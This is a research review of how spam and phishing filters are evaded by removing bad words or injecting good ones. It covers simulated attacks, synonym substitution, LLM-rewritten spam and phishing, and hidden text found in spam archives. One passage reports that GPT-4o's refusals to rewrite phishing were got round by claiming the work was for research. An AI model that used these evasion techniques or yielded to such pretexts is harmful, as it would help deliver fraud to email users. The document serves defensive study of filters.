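They tested an optimised version of the algorithm on naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, again with 10% false positives. The attacker could change only words from one of three lists, except during the initial search for a word that changes the filter's classification. They ran the algorithm 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

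| Words the attacker could change | Median changes, naive Bayes | Median test messages | Median changes, maximum entropy | Median test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 | 12 | 9,000 |

More than half of the solutions were within 17% of the smallest possible number of changes, and the worst used 50% more than the minimum. Some messages were much harder to disguise than others. With the full dictionary, the largest solution took 723 changes against naive Bayes and 49 against maximum entropy.

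The medians leave out runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the filter's decision (16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually get around this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

With the full dictionary, the medians of 23 and 10 changes are close to the 29 and 9 words that the best injection attack needed, but the two experiments aren't comparable, so the similarity doesn't show that a spammer gains little from also being able to remove words. Given the same message and equally good information, an attacker who can add and remove words should never need more changes than one who can only add them, yet the maximum entropy figure is higher in the combined attack (10 against 9). The ACRE medians exclude failed runs and include solutions that aren't optimal,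 whereas the injection figures describe one list of words applied to all the blocked spam.

The word lists may also have made removal look weaker than it is. A general English dictionary probably includes few brand names or misspellings, which can be among the strongest bad words in a spam message.

### Comparing filters as the budget grows

Biggio and colleagues asked whether seeing their eight logistic regression and SVM filters under attack would change which one a designer chose. They trained the filters on the first 10,000 emails of the TREC 2007 collection, in chronological order, and tested them on the next 10,000.

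The simulated attacker used the optimal attack from the previous section on every spam message in the test set. Obfuscated and inserted words counted toward the same limit, which Biggio and colleagues raised with each repeat of the test.

Each filter's score combined the amounts of spam it caught at false positive rates from 0 to 10%. Without an attack, the eight filters scored nearly the same. Under attack, their scores fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every limit on how many words the attacker could change, but even this filter caught no spam once the limit reached a few dozen words.

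The experiment doesn't show why that filter did best. A larger vocabulary gives the attacker more good words to choose from, which should make evasion easier, but it may also spread the evidence over more words, so that each change has less effect. Similarly, when Lowd and Meek retrained their maximum entropy filter to keep its weights smaller, each injection attack needed 60% to 100% more words. Spreading the evidence should also help against removal, as the earlier calculation with equal weights showed, but neither experiment tested this directly.

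This simulation could easily have separated the two attacks. Skipping the good words in the attacker's ranked list would give a removal attack, and skipping the bad words would give an injection attack. Running both alongside the original attack on the same messages would show how much each contributes at every budget. Zhang and colleagues, who studied feature selection with a linear SVM, also had removal and injection share a budget, which was up to 20 words.

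### Experiments that separate the attacks

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured removal and injection separately on a linear filter. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* comes closest, but it tested them on six neural networks. These networks don't add up one weight per word as a linear filter does, so the results may not apply to linear filters.

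In the main experiment, the researchers ran each word on its own through one of the networks, an LSTM (a type that processes words in order), and recorded the network's estimated probability that it was spam. They used these scores to choose which 3% of the words in the Enron email collection to delete. In a separate test, they left the spam intact and added one sentence typical of legitimate mail. The table gives the percentage of all messages, spam and legitimate, that five of the networks classified correctly.

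| Network | No attack | Words deleted | Sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.56 | 65.35 | 98.43 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.08 | 80.49 | 95.86 |
| Dense (a basic neural network) | 98.40 | 79.58 | 91.18 |
| Transformer | 97.17 | 85.66 | 96.26 |
| DistilBERT (a small pre-trained language model) | 97.31 | 81.26 | 92.20 |

The table omits the sixth network because its results for an added legitimate sentence and an added spam sentence appear to have been swapped.

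Deletion did more damage than the added sentence to all five networks. The paper labels almost all of the additional errors false positives, but judging by its explanation, they were spam messages that got through. If so, the LSTM let through 1% of the spam before either attack, 3% after the added sentence, and 72% after deletion.

This doesn't settle which attack is stronger, because the budgets were too different. One sentence is a small injection attack, and a spammer could easily add ten. Lowd and Meek's attacks without test messages needed more than a hundred words. The LSTM probably did worst because its own scores were also used to choose which words to delete.

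Deletion worked only when the attacker chose the right words. When the researchers chose the words to delete by two other methods, the LSTM still classified more than 96% of messages correctly.

The result also depended on how the words were removed. Replacing the selected words with an unknown-word marker, much as an unfamiliar misspelling would, reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 55.38%. Replacing them with synonyms left it at 96.34%, partly because many of the words had no available synonym and stayed unchanged. A spammer who wants to keep the message's meaning may therefore have far fewer changes to choose from than a simulation that can delete any word.

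The same paper summarises an earlier study by Ozkan and colleagues, who tested naive Bayes and SVM filters. Adding or substituting words reduced accuracy significantly, while obfuscating or splitting them had limited effects. The summary doesn't give the number of words changed in each attack, so the difference might come from the size of the attacks. Still, the results suggest that findings for one form of removal shouldn't be assumed to apply to the others, even though they all change a word's entry in the vector from 1 to 0.

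### What a word vector leaves out

A word vector doesn't show whether anyone could write the altered message, or whether it would still work as an advertisement. This matters less for injection, because the spammer can leave the advertisement alone and add the new words elsewhere. Lowd and Meek suggested copying paragraphs from the internet that contain many good words, or using a language model to write sentences around them. A spammer can therefore work almost any set of added words into a real message that still contains the whole advertisement.

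Removing words changes the sales pitch itself. A program can instantly set the entry for "pills" to 0, but a spammer who removes the word has to find another way to tell the reader what is for sale.

Malware researchers have a similar problem, because an altered program still has to work. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* questions what a "small" change means for features that are either present or absent. Replacing a command that writes a file with one that reads a file is a single substitution, but it reverses that operation. Similarly, replacing "pills" in a spam message with either "tablets" or "plans" changes one word, but only the version with "tablets" still advertises pills.

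Biggio and colleagues allow for such limits in their general method, which lets a designer rule out changes that would stop an attack from working. In their spam experiment, though, the attacker could insert or obfuscate any word and was limited only in how many words could be changed.

Even simulations that alter the text don't necessarily test whether people can read it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* measured only how the filters classified the altered messages. Inserting random letters into the selected words reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 64.43%, about as far as deleting them did. For the setting used in that test, the paper gives the example of "localhost" disguised as "loscahblhost".

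## Rewritten spam sent through working filters

Some researchers have rewritten real messages, rather than only altering word vectors, and sent them through filters that people use, such as SpamAssassin and Gmail. These trials show whether an attacker can find replacement words and how much those words help when a filter also checks headers and links. None of the trials ran an injection attack on the same messages, so they don't show whether removal works better than injection.

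### Replacing suspicious words with synonyms

Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues (2007), in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, automated the replacement of suspicious words with synonyms to evade Bayesian filters without adding anything to the message. Spammers often padded their messages with innocent words, but a block of unrelated words is itself a sign of spam, and some filters could already detect it. Replacing words with synonyms leaves no such block. In 2003, a report by J. Bowers had shown that replacing suspicious words by hand lowered a message's spam probability, but this was too slow for a spammer.

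The attack works only if the recipient's filter scores words roughly as the spammer expects. Karlberger and colleagues thought this likely, because spammers send the same messages to many people, so different filters are trained on similar spam. They also checked whether the vocabulary of spam changes too quickly for a spammer to keep up. Using about 514,000 spam messages from 2006, they listed the 100 most common words for each month in each of three public archives. On average, about 80 of one month's top 100 words were also in another month's top 100, and about 94 were in its top 200. The least similar pair of months shared 63 words.

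This is only indirect evidence that filters agree with one another. The test didn't cover legitimate mail, which also affects the weights and probably varies more from person to person. The lists may also have contained many ordinary words such as "the", which are common in any month's mail.

To find out which words to replace, Karlberger and colleagues trained SpamAssassin's Bayesian component on about 18,000 spam messages and 12,000 legitimate ones. Their program then did the following for each message:

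1. Select every word with a spam probability above a chosen limit, either 60% or 80%.
2. Use the context to work out the word's part of speech and meaning. "Car", for example, can mean an automobile or the cabin of an elevator.
3. Look up alternatives in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. These include more general terms, such as "motor vehicle" for "car".
4. Substitute the alternative with the lowest spam probability.

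One version of the program picked an alternative at random instead, so that filters would take longer to learn the replacements. Another version also disguised some words by changing a letter, for example from "i" to "1", but only if the word's spam probability was above 95% and the program had found no better synonym.

They tested the program on 100 randomly chosen spam messages from May 2007, after removing every header except the subject line. They also corrected words that the original spammers had disguised, so that the program could look them up. The table shows how many of the 100 each filter failed to recognise as spam. DSPAM is another open-source filter.

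| Version of the messages | SpamAssassin | DSPAM | Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitution | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Words above 80% replaced | 30 | 46 | 22 |
| Words above 60% replaced | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| Words above 60% replaced at random | 32 | 54 | 21 |
| Words above 60% replaced, some letters changed | 32 | 56 | 23 |

The strongest version of the attack more than doubled the number of messages that DSPAM missed, but SpamAssassin missed only 7 more and Gmail only 8 more. Random replacement worked about as well as always choosing the lowest-scoring synonym, so a spammer could vary the wording without weakening the attack much. With only 100 messages, differences of two or three between versions could easily be due to chance.

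The Gmail result also suggests that a spammer doesn't need to know the recipient's filter. Karlberger and colleagues had no access to Gmail's word probabilities, and their program chose replacements using SpamAssassin's, but every version of the attack got a few more messages through Gmail.

Most of the benefit came from replacing the most suspicious words, as expected from ranking the changes by weight. With the 80% limit, the program tried to replace an average of 19 words per message and found synonyms for about 13 of them. This got 21 more messages past DSPAM. With the 60% limit, it tried to replace 36 words and found synonyms for about 28, but the extra replacements got only 7 more messages through.

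### Why SpamAssassin still caught most of the rewritten spam

SpamAssassin's Bayesian scores fell sharply, even though it classified few messages differently. The Bayesian component adds between −2.599 and 3.5 points to a message's total, and the default threshold for spam is 5 points. Before substitution, 30% of the messages had the highest Bayesian score and 10% had the lowest. After the strongest version of the attack, 2% had the highest and 25% had the lowest.

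The rest of the total comes from other evidence, including lists of web addresses associated with spam. Some of the test messages received more than 10 points for a single listed address. Such a message would have more than 7.4 points even with the lowest possible Bayesian score, unless other evidence lowered its total. Rewording alone would therefore be unlikely to get it past the filter.

Evidence from outside the text makes a filter harder to evade by either word injection or word removal, but it doesn't make one attack easier to stop than the other. Moving the Bayesian score from its highest value to its lowest reduces the total by about 6.1 points, whether the spammer adds good words or removes bad ones.

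A listed address works like a bad word with a very large weight. The spammer can remove it by switching to a new one, and Karlberger and colleagues suggested changing addresses frequently or hosting the pages on compromised computers. This takes more work than looking up synonyms, and a budget that counts only words leaves out that extra work.

DSPAM depended much more on its Bayesian classifier, so its results are a better guide to how substitution affects a filter that relies mainly on words. But it missed a quarter of the test spam even without substitution.

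### Where the synonyms ran out

The program found no synonym for 23% of the words it tried to replace with the 60% limit, and for 29% with the 80% limit. The average number of available synonyms fell from 1.92 to 1.65. The words a spammer most needs to replace therefore seem to have fewer synonyms than milder ones.

Brand names such as "Viagra" have no synonyms, so a spammer can only obfuscate them, for example by changing letters. Changing letters got one more message past SpamAssassin, three more past DSPAM and none past Gmail. Karlberger and colleagues concluded that filters were quite robust to simple character changes. However, the program changed letters only in the most suspicious words that had no better synonym, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a spammer disguised every bad word.

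Many of the replacements were clumsy. The program changed "link" to "nexus" and "go" to "locomote". In an advertisement for the diet product Hoodia, it changed "weight loss results" to "weight passing results" and "products" to "merchandises", but left the name "Hoodia" in the text.

Karlberger and colleagues suggested that a spammer could generate several versions of each message and have a person pick the ones that sounded reasonable. Random replacement could produce an average of 992 versions per message. The researchers didn't test whether readers would understand the rewritten advertisements or still buy anything.

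### Spam reworded by a language model

A language model can rewrite whole sentences, so it doesn't need a synonym for each bad word. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make spam less aggressive and replace spam-like words while keeping every link. The messages came from SpamAssassin's public collection and were almost 20 years old.

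They sent the rewritten messages through SpamAssassin in two forms. One kept the original headers, with anonymised addresses and a new date. The other kept only a few basic headers, such as the sender, subject and date, so that the verdict would depend more on the text. For both forms, they counted only messages that SpamAssassin had blocked before the rewriting.

For comparison, they tried a simpler attack that replaced words from a list of more than 750 "spam words" with milder alternatives.

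| Headers | Attack | Messages sent | Messages that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Word list | 1,457 | 6 (0.4%) |
| Original | Language model | 1,135 | 107 (9.4%) |
| Minimal | Word list | 189 | 0 (0%) |
| Minimal | Language model | 137 | 101 (73.7%) |

The 73.7% figure applies to a small and unusual group of messages. With minimal headers, SpamAssassin let through 1,902 of 2,091 spam messages (91%) before anyone reworded them, apparently because it had been relying on the headers to catch most of this spam. The language model worked well on the few messages that SpamAssassin still blocked, but a spammer gains little from rewriting a message that would have got through anyway.

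When the messages kept their original headers, rewriting got only 9.4% of the blocked spam through. The text was only part of the evidence in these messages, as in the 2007 test, and the model had to leave the links unchanged.

It's also unclear how much the experiment shows about linear filters. Josten and Weis ran SpamAssassin in its default configuration and don't report training its Bayesian component. SpamAssassin also uses fixed rules that match suspicious features in the text, so the rewriting may have evaded those rules instead of lowering a learned word score.

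The word list did far worse than the synonym program of 2007, although both replaced single words. One likely reason is that the list came from an online guide to words that senders should avoid in 2023, whereas Karlberger and colleagues had looked up which words a trained filter associated with spam. The filters and messages also differed, so the results don't show how much the choice of words mattered.

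Josten and Weis measured how close the rewritten messages were in meaning to the originals. The average similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means an identical meaning, but this doesn't show whether the sales pitch survived. *Large Language Models as a Cyber Threat* (Josten, 2025), a poster about planned follow-up work, gives an example in which the original sentence offers to put the reader's website "in the fast lane" and the new version just invites the reader to get in touch "for more information". The new version contains fewer suspicious words, but it no longer mentions what the sender is offering.

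### Reworded phishing and linear filters

Better evidence on linear filters comes from phishing emails, which are meant to trick readers into handing over passwords or money. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite phishing emails and tested them on three working filters and three classifiers they had trained themselves. One of their two collections, the Nazario dataset, supplied 600 phishing emails and 600 legitimate ones.

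The model received two kinds of prompt. The first told it to avoid urgency, deadlines, sums of money and generic greetings, and to keep the same core topic. The second also included three examples of successful rewriting. The table shows how many of the 600 phishing emails each filter missed, rather than the paper's detection rates, because those appear to mix up two columns.

| Filter | Original emails | Rewritten from instructions | Rewritten with examples |
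|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 |
| Logistic regression | 31 | 85 | 140 |
| SVM | 45 | 67 | 179 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint (a commercial filter) | 8 | 46 | 95 |

After the stronger rewriting, naive Bayes missed 30% of the phishing emails, up from 5.5%, and logistic regression missed 23%, up from 5%. The working filters missed fewer emails to begin with and still missed fewer than naive Bayes and the SVM afterwards, but the rewriting affected them too. Gmail missed more than ten times as many emails as before.

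These versions of naive Bayes and logistic regression used TF-IDF values instead of ones and zeros. TF-IDF gives a word a larger value if it is frequent in the message and rare elsewhere. Logistic regression is still linear with these values, so removing a bad word lowers the score in the same way. The SVM may or may not have been linear, since some SVMs use curved boundaries.

The second collection contained 400 longer emails about financial scams, such as offers of large payments. Naive Bayes missed 12 of the originals, 51 of the emails rewritten from instructions, and 64 of those rewritten with examples. Logistic regression missed 7, 65 and 73. The examples made much less difference than in the first collection.

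The results don't isolate the effect of removing bad words, because the rewriting may also have injected good ones. Afane and colleagues found that the model replaced terms such as "urgent" and "large payment" with "membership", "confirmation" and "account update", which are more common in legitimate mail. The prompt also told the model to greet the recipient properly. Some of the new words may therefore have had negative weights.

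The same applies to any substitution that uses a good word. If "pills" has a weight of 1.8 and its replacement has a weight of −0.3, the score falls by 2.1, and only 1.8 of that comes from the removal. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to rescore each message with the weights of the new good words set to zero.

Afane and colleagues also retrained their classifiers on data that included rewritten emails. They report accuracy gains of 10% to 13% on a test set of rewritten phishing emails. That test set contained no legitimate emails, so the result doesn't show whether the retrained classifiers also blocked more legitimate mail.

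An earlier experiment on text messages did test the two attacks separately on a linear filter. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* summarises this 2020 study by Kuchipudi and colleagues, in which synonyms, injected good words and extra spaces inside spam words each deceived a Bayesian classifier. The summary doesn't give the success rates, so readers can't tell from it which attack was strongest.

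In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) later tested ten phishing detectors without retraining them. The detectors used a variety of methods and included the open-source filters SpamAssassin and Rspamd. Nine of the ten did worse on text generated by language models than on text written by people. The score of the detector that did best on human-written text fell from 0.78 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. But the human-written and generated messages came from different datasets, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

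### Whether fluent rewriting overcomes the limits found in 2007

A language model avoids the synonym program's clumsiest failures, such as replacing "link" with "nexus". It can also remove a word that has no synonym by rewording the sentence. Rewriting is cheap. Josten and Weis paid about 0.17 cents to rewrite each message, and a spammer can send each rewritten message to thousands of people.

Product names are still hard to remove. Afane and colleagues gave an example in which a threat to block an email account became a polite notice about an available upgrade. The notice still included a request to click a link, which was all the phishing email needed. A spammer selling Viagra has to say so in the email or leave that to the linked page. Results from phishing may therefore overstate how easily a language model can remove bad words from advertisements.

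The link is still there in either case, and changing the text doesn't take its web address off a blocklist. In the tests by Josten and Weis and by Afane and colleagues, the model didn't change the sender's details either. A language model makes it easier to lower the word score, but the spammer still needs a web address that isn't blocklisted and a sender that the filter doesn't penalize.

Language models may also refuse to rewrite spam. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 19% of the requests with original headers and 24% of those with minimal headers, and GPT-4o refused nearly 95% of the same requests. But Afane and colleagues got GPT-4o to comply by telling it that the rewritten emails were for research. Refusals by commercial services are unlikely to stop a determined spammer, who can also run a model locally, as Liu and Stirewalt (2026) did in *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based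 Phishing Detectors*.

It is still unclear whether readers respond to the rewritten messages. Afane and colleagues argue that a calm, professional tone makes phishing more convincing, but they measured only how filters classified the messages. Toning down a sales message might make the offer less attractive, as Graham expected in 2003.

### Results from neural filters

Most direct comparisons of removal and injection used neural filters. The largest, described earlier, is in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*. Before training the networks, the researchers deleted all links and numbers from the emails, so these filters had no equivalent of SpamAssassin's list of suspicious addresses.

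The earlier accuracy figures combine missed spam with blocked legitimate mail. The next table gives only the percentage of spam that got through the same five networks (original calculation). It again treats the errors labelled "false positives" as missed spam.

| Network | No attack | One legitimate sentence added | Words replaced with synonyms | Words deleted by spam score | Words deleted by attention |
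|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 3 | 7 | 72 | 4 |
| LSTM with attention | 1 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 6 |
| Dense | 1 | 18 | 6 | 42 | 5 |
| Transformer | 3 | 5 | 5 | 28 | 9 |
| DistilBERT | 5 | 16 | 10 | 38 | 14 |

The researchers used the LSTM's spam scores to choose which words to replace with synonyms and, in the fourth test, which to delete. For the last column, they used attention weights, which indicate how heavily a network weighted each word.

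When the researchers used attention weights to choose the words, the added sentence did more damage to three of the five networks than either deletion or synonyms did. The advantage of removal therefore depended on picking the right words and being able to delete them outright. The 2007 program could pick the right words but had to find replacements for them.

Rewriting whole sentences with a language model might have worked better than using synonyms, but the researchers didn't try it. They had GPT-3.5 write 500 new spam messages and 500 new legitimate ones, and used them to test the networks they had trained on the Enron collection. Five networks classified only 32% to 46% of the messages correctly, worse than guessing, while DistilBERT classified 71% correctly.

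Those results don't necessarily mean that spam written by a language model gets past neural filters. If the columns mean the same thing as in the other attacks, the LSTM caught 428 of the 500 spam messages but also blocked 472 of the 500 legitimate ones. DistilBERT blocked only 10 legitimate messages but missed 280 spam messages. The paper's discussion describes the LSTM as missing spam, so the labels may be inconsistent. The messages were also new, so they don't show what happens when someone removes bad words from existing spam.

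Afane and colleagues also used language models as filters. Of the 400 financial scam emails, GPT-4 missed 1 before rewriting and 35 after the rewrite with examples, while Gemini missed 14 before and 89 after. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may do better, but the results suggest that rewriting can affect filters that use the meaning of a whole message as well as those that score its words separately.

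Liu and Stirewalt compared word injection with rewriting by a language model, apparently using DistilBERT as the filter. The filter detected 99.7% of phishing emails before the attacks. Adding harmless words lowered this to 95.9% at the start of the email and 99.0% at the end, while rewriting lowered it to 88.0%. In their poster, they don't report how many words they added, so a longer injection might have matched the rewriting. They also call insertion in the middle of the email the strongest position-based attack, but give no detection rate for it.

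## What spam in circulation shows

Archives of real spam contain many messages with disguised bad words and many with added text, so spammers have used both removal and injection. It's much harder to tell which they used more, because omitting a bad word or using a milder one leaves nothing odd in the message to count.

### Hidden text in trapped spam, 2003 to 2018

*Exploring Content Concealment in Email* examines spam for text that a filter would process but a person wouldn't see. It uses Bruce Guenter's Spam Archive, which collects spam through honeypots (addresses set up to attract it) and stores each message exactly as it arrived. The study covers 2003 to 2018, when the archive received 8.3 million emails.

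About 60% of those emails contained no displayed HTML, the markup language that lets a sender hide text. The researchers excluded these, along with emails that loaded images from the web, weren't in English, or might not display reliably. That left 1.2 million emails.

For each remaining email, a program made two lists of words, one from the email's source with the markup stripped out, as a filter might do, and one from a screenshot of the displayed email, using text recognition. The researchers then drew a sample that covered every year, short and long emails, and small and large differences between the two lists. They checked the sample by hand and discarded 499 emails with language or processing errors. Of the 984 left, 370 contained concealed text.

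| Category | Emails | Share of the 984 | What the spammer hid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added paragraph | 214 | 22% | A block of text, such as a passage from a book |
| Disrupted word | 186 | 19% | Extra characters inside a spam-like word |
| Inserted word | 23 | 2% | Whole words within a suspicious sentence |

Disrupting a word is a form of obfuscation, and therefore a form of bad word removal. In a mortgage advertisement from 2004, the spammer disrupted the word "dear" by putting letters one pixel high inside it.

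Adding a paragraph to a spam email is a form of word injection. One email from 2007 displays a greeting, a promise to solve the reader's problems and a link. Below them is a long passage about software design in white type on a white background.

The inserted words are harder to classify. Spammers use them to break up suspicious phrases. A linear filter ignores word order, so these insertions help against it only if they happen to be good words. The researchers found no examples after 2011 and suggested that the trick may have worked less well than the others or taken too much manual effort.

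The totals imply that 38 emails had both an added paragraph and disrupted words (original calculation), about a fifth of all the emails with disrupted words. Some spammers evidently combined removal with injection, as the best attack under a budget often does.

The percentages aren't rates for spam in general, because the researchers deliberately sampled across the whole range of differences between the two lists. Emails with a lot of hidden text probably make up more of the sample than of the archive. The method also misses any change that the reader can see, since the text is the same in the source and on the screen. Such changes include misspellings like "Che4p", substitutions like "tablets" in place of "pills", and padding in ordinary black type.

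### Techniques that persisted and techniques that died out

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Calton Pu and Steve Webb tracked how spammers' methods changed over about three years. They ran messages from SpamArchive, a public collection, through SpamAssassin, which applies hundreds of tests, and calculated the share of each month's spam that matched each test. In *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), Irwin and Friedman put the size of the collection at 38,889 messages a month, or about 1.4 million in total.

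Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 spam messages from July 2003 to August 2007. These came from one personal mail server and a system serving about 3,000 school users. The table shows how many SpamAssassin tests followed each trend.

| Trend | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Persisted to the end of the study | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Died out | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
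| Mixed or highly variable | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

In both studies, about half the tests stopped matching much spam. But the table counts tests for rare and common tricks equally, and many of SpamAssassin's tests check headers or blacklists instead of words. The table therefore doesn't show that spammers gave up half of their ways of hiding bad words. The two columns also aren't closely comparable, because Irwin and Friedman used a different set of tests and had to devise their own method for sorting the trends, as Pu and Webb hadn't published theirs.

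Pu and Webb report that obfuscation with HTML, such as splitting a word with invisible markup, became common in 2003 and then slowly declined. Illegal characters in subject lines persisted, but they don't necessarily disguise a bad word.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) asked whether filters had caused these trends. They ran 2,223,353 messages that spam traps had collected from 1998 to 2010 through each of six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, using only the rules that examine a message's content. The messages were probably collected for the archive that the concealment researchers later used.

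SpamAssassin's rules against HTML obfuscation first appeared in its June 2004 version. Guerra and colleagues concluded that spammers had dropped the technique because filters could detect it. But the decline began around the end of 2003, so those rules can't explain all of it. Other filters may have detected the technique earlier. Illegal characters in subject lines, however, became more common after SpamAssassin started checking for them in 2003, and declined only after 2008.

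Most techniques became less common, sometimes quickly, once a new version could detect them. The version released in January 2007 matched more rules than any other version on over 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

Techniques that persisted did not necessarily work. Guerra and colleagues point out that some spammers may have kept using old techniques because they had old software or wrongly believed the techniques still worked.

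A technique that seems to have disappeared may still be in use in another form. Irwin and Friedman suggest that spammers altered their techniques until the existing tests no longer matched. For example, one SpamAssassin rule matches four misspellings of "Viagra". If spammers switched to a fifth, the rule would match less and less spam even though they were disguising the word as often as before.

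### Disguised words in live mail, 2003 and 2004

Hotmail had a better way of sampling spam. Its volunteers, like those in Lowd and Meek's study, labelled random messages from their own mail, so a message could enter the sample without a filter catching it or a user deciding to report it. By 2004, they were labelling tens of thousands of messages a day.

Geoff Hulten of Microsoft compared two sets of spam from about a year apart. According to conference notes published by Apache (2004), spammers obscured words in up to 20% of the spam in the 2004 set. They had also begun a form of injection that adds links to respectable websites rather than words. These links appeared in none of the 2003 spam but 10% of the 2004 spam.

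The average spam message contained 1.33 tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004. eWeek's *Academics Enlist in Spam Battle* (2004) gives faking the sender's domain as an example of a trick, so these averages cover more than changes to words.

*Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) gives separate Hotmail figures for two ways of disguising a word such as "free".

| Technique | Share of spam in 2003 | Share of spam in 2004 |
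|---|---|---|
| Writing a letter as an HTML code | 5% | 0% |
| Splitting the word with HTML comments or other tags | 7% | 15% |

Both tricks worked because busy mail servers lacked the capacity to process all the HTML in every message. But codes for ordinary letters are rare in legitimate mail, so filters could treat the codes as a sign of spam. Spammers stopped using them soon after Hotmail and others began filtering this way. Spammers could split a word in many more ways, some hard to detect, and they doubled their use of that technique. If Hotmail had counted only encoded letters, spammers would have seemed to be giving up on removing bad words.

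*Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) analysed a much larger sample, 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos collected through honeypots from July 2003 to April 2004. Spammers had used some kind of trick in 80% of them. About 20% contained simple disguises such as asterisks, extra spaces or accented letters, and 10% had an obscured web address. Invisible text containing good words also remained popular.

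Sophos found that spammers were using HTML comments less often, while Hotmail saw more split words. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Hotmail's figure includes other tags. Graham-Cumming describes a new trick of putting a zero-width image in the middle of "Viagra", so spammers may have been replacing comments with other tags. They may also have tailored their messages to Hotmail. Goodman and his co-authors note that spammers opened accounts with large providers and sent test messages until they found a version that got through. Spammers wouldn't do that with a honeypot, because its owner doesn't tell them what arrived.

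### Why clean removal goes uncounted

Researchers who know what to look for can easily recognise misspellings, hidden letters and blocks of white text, but not a missing word. If a spammer writes "cheap, order today" and leaves "pills" for the linked page, the email has the same words as one whose author never meant to mention pills.

The share of spam with no tricks rose over Sophos's ten months of data. Graham-Cumming thought some spammers had realised that tricks made their messages easier to spot, and he expected the cleverer ones to use fewer in 2005. Some of the trick-free spam may therefore have come from spammers who chose their words carefully, and the rest may have come from spammers who made no attempt to evade filters, but a count of tricks does not distinguish between the two groups.

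Counting only visible traces could reverse a comparison between injection and removal. Suppose that out of 1,000 spam messages, 200 contain hidden good words, 150 contain disguised bad words, and 250 have had their bad words cleanly replaced, leaving no trace (invented figures). A researcher who counts traces would find 200 cases of injection and 150 of removal, and might conclude that injection was more common, even though spammers had used removal in 400 messages, twice as many.

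Hotmail's method only partly solves this problem. A volunteer can recognise a politely worded advertisement as spam, so spam without bad words does get into the sample. But the volunteer can't tell which words the spammer left out.

Some collections also leave out successful attacks. Irwin and Friedman got 101,170 messages from the personal mail server, whose owner had gathered them by hand and with blacklists, checks on the sending server and Bayesian filters. Spam that got past all the automatic checks entered the collection only if the owner sorted it by hand. The school messages had the opposite bias, because they had already passed blacklists and sender checks on another server.

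Honeypots avoid this kind of selection because they keep everything they receive. They still don't show whether a message would have reached anyone's inbox. The 186 emails with disrupted words prove that spammers tried the technique, but some of those emails may never have got past a filter.

Even people who ran filters found success hard to measure. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman tested old and new filters on old and new mail and found that the age of the mail made no real difference to performance. But spammers adapted to some techniques within a week of deployment, even though those techniques had worked well on Hotmail's past mail. The researchers couldn't tell whether spam was becoming harder to filter or spammers were rotating through their tricks. The counts from archives and live mail therefore show that spammers remove bad words, but not how often this works or whether they do it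 more than they inject good ones.

Measuring clean removal would require some idea of what the message said before. One approach would be to group messages that advertise the same web page and compare their wording over time. Webb (2006) reports that in all but one month of a three-year period, 85% to 95% of SpamArchive messages contained at least one web address, so there would be plenty of material. If "pills" disappeared from later versions of an advertisement, the spammer had probably removed it. The method would lose track of spammers who changed their web addresses, couldn't prove that a change in wording was made because of a filter, and wouldn't help with spammers who avoided bad words from the start.

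All of these samples end by 2018, so they can't show how often spammers now reword messages with language models. Fluent rewriting makes clean removal even harder to count because it needs no misspellings or hidden characters. Emails don't normally record what wrote their text, so researchers have to infer from the wording whether a model wrote it, and some legitimate senders use the same models. Even a correct inference wouldn't reveal which bad words the model left out, or whether the spammer had intended to use them.

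## Why defences against injected words leave removal open

Researchers have tested several defences against word injection, and some work well, but those tests did not remove any of the spam's own words. Apart from one accidental result on malware, we can therefore only infer how removal would affect the same defences.

### Non-negative filters

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* tests spam filters on two public email collections, TREC 2006 (37,822 messages) and TREC 2007 (75,419), each about two-thirds spam. The filters used logistic regression and recorded which of the 10,000 most common words a message contained. For each collection, the researchers trained an ordinary filter and a non-negative one, whose weights cannot fall below zero. This constraint is easy to apply because a training program can adjust the weights as usual and reset any negative weight to zero after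 each step.

The simulated attacker knew every weight and appended the words with the most negative weights to each spam message. Against the ordinary filters, 7 words got all the 2006 spam through and 4 words got all the 2007 spam through. Lowd and Meek's best attacks, which had to find good words from the filter's verdicts alone, needed 9 to 29 words to get half of the blocked spam through. The ordinary filters were also trained with lasso, which may have helped the attacker because it sets many weights to zero, so the verdict depends on fewer words.

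Adding words never got spam past the non-negative filters, as the proof given earlier guarantees. But these filters were less accurate than filters that allow negative weights when there was no attack.

| Collection | Filter | Accuracy | Spam caught | Legitimate mail blocked |
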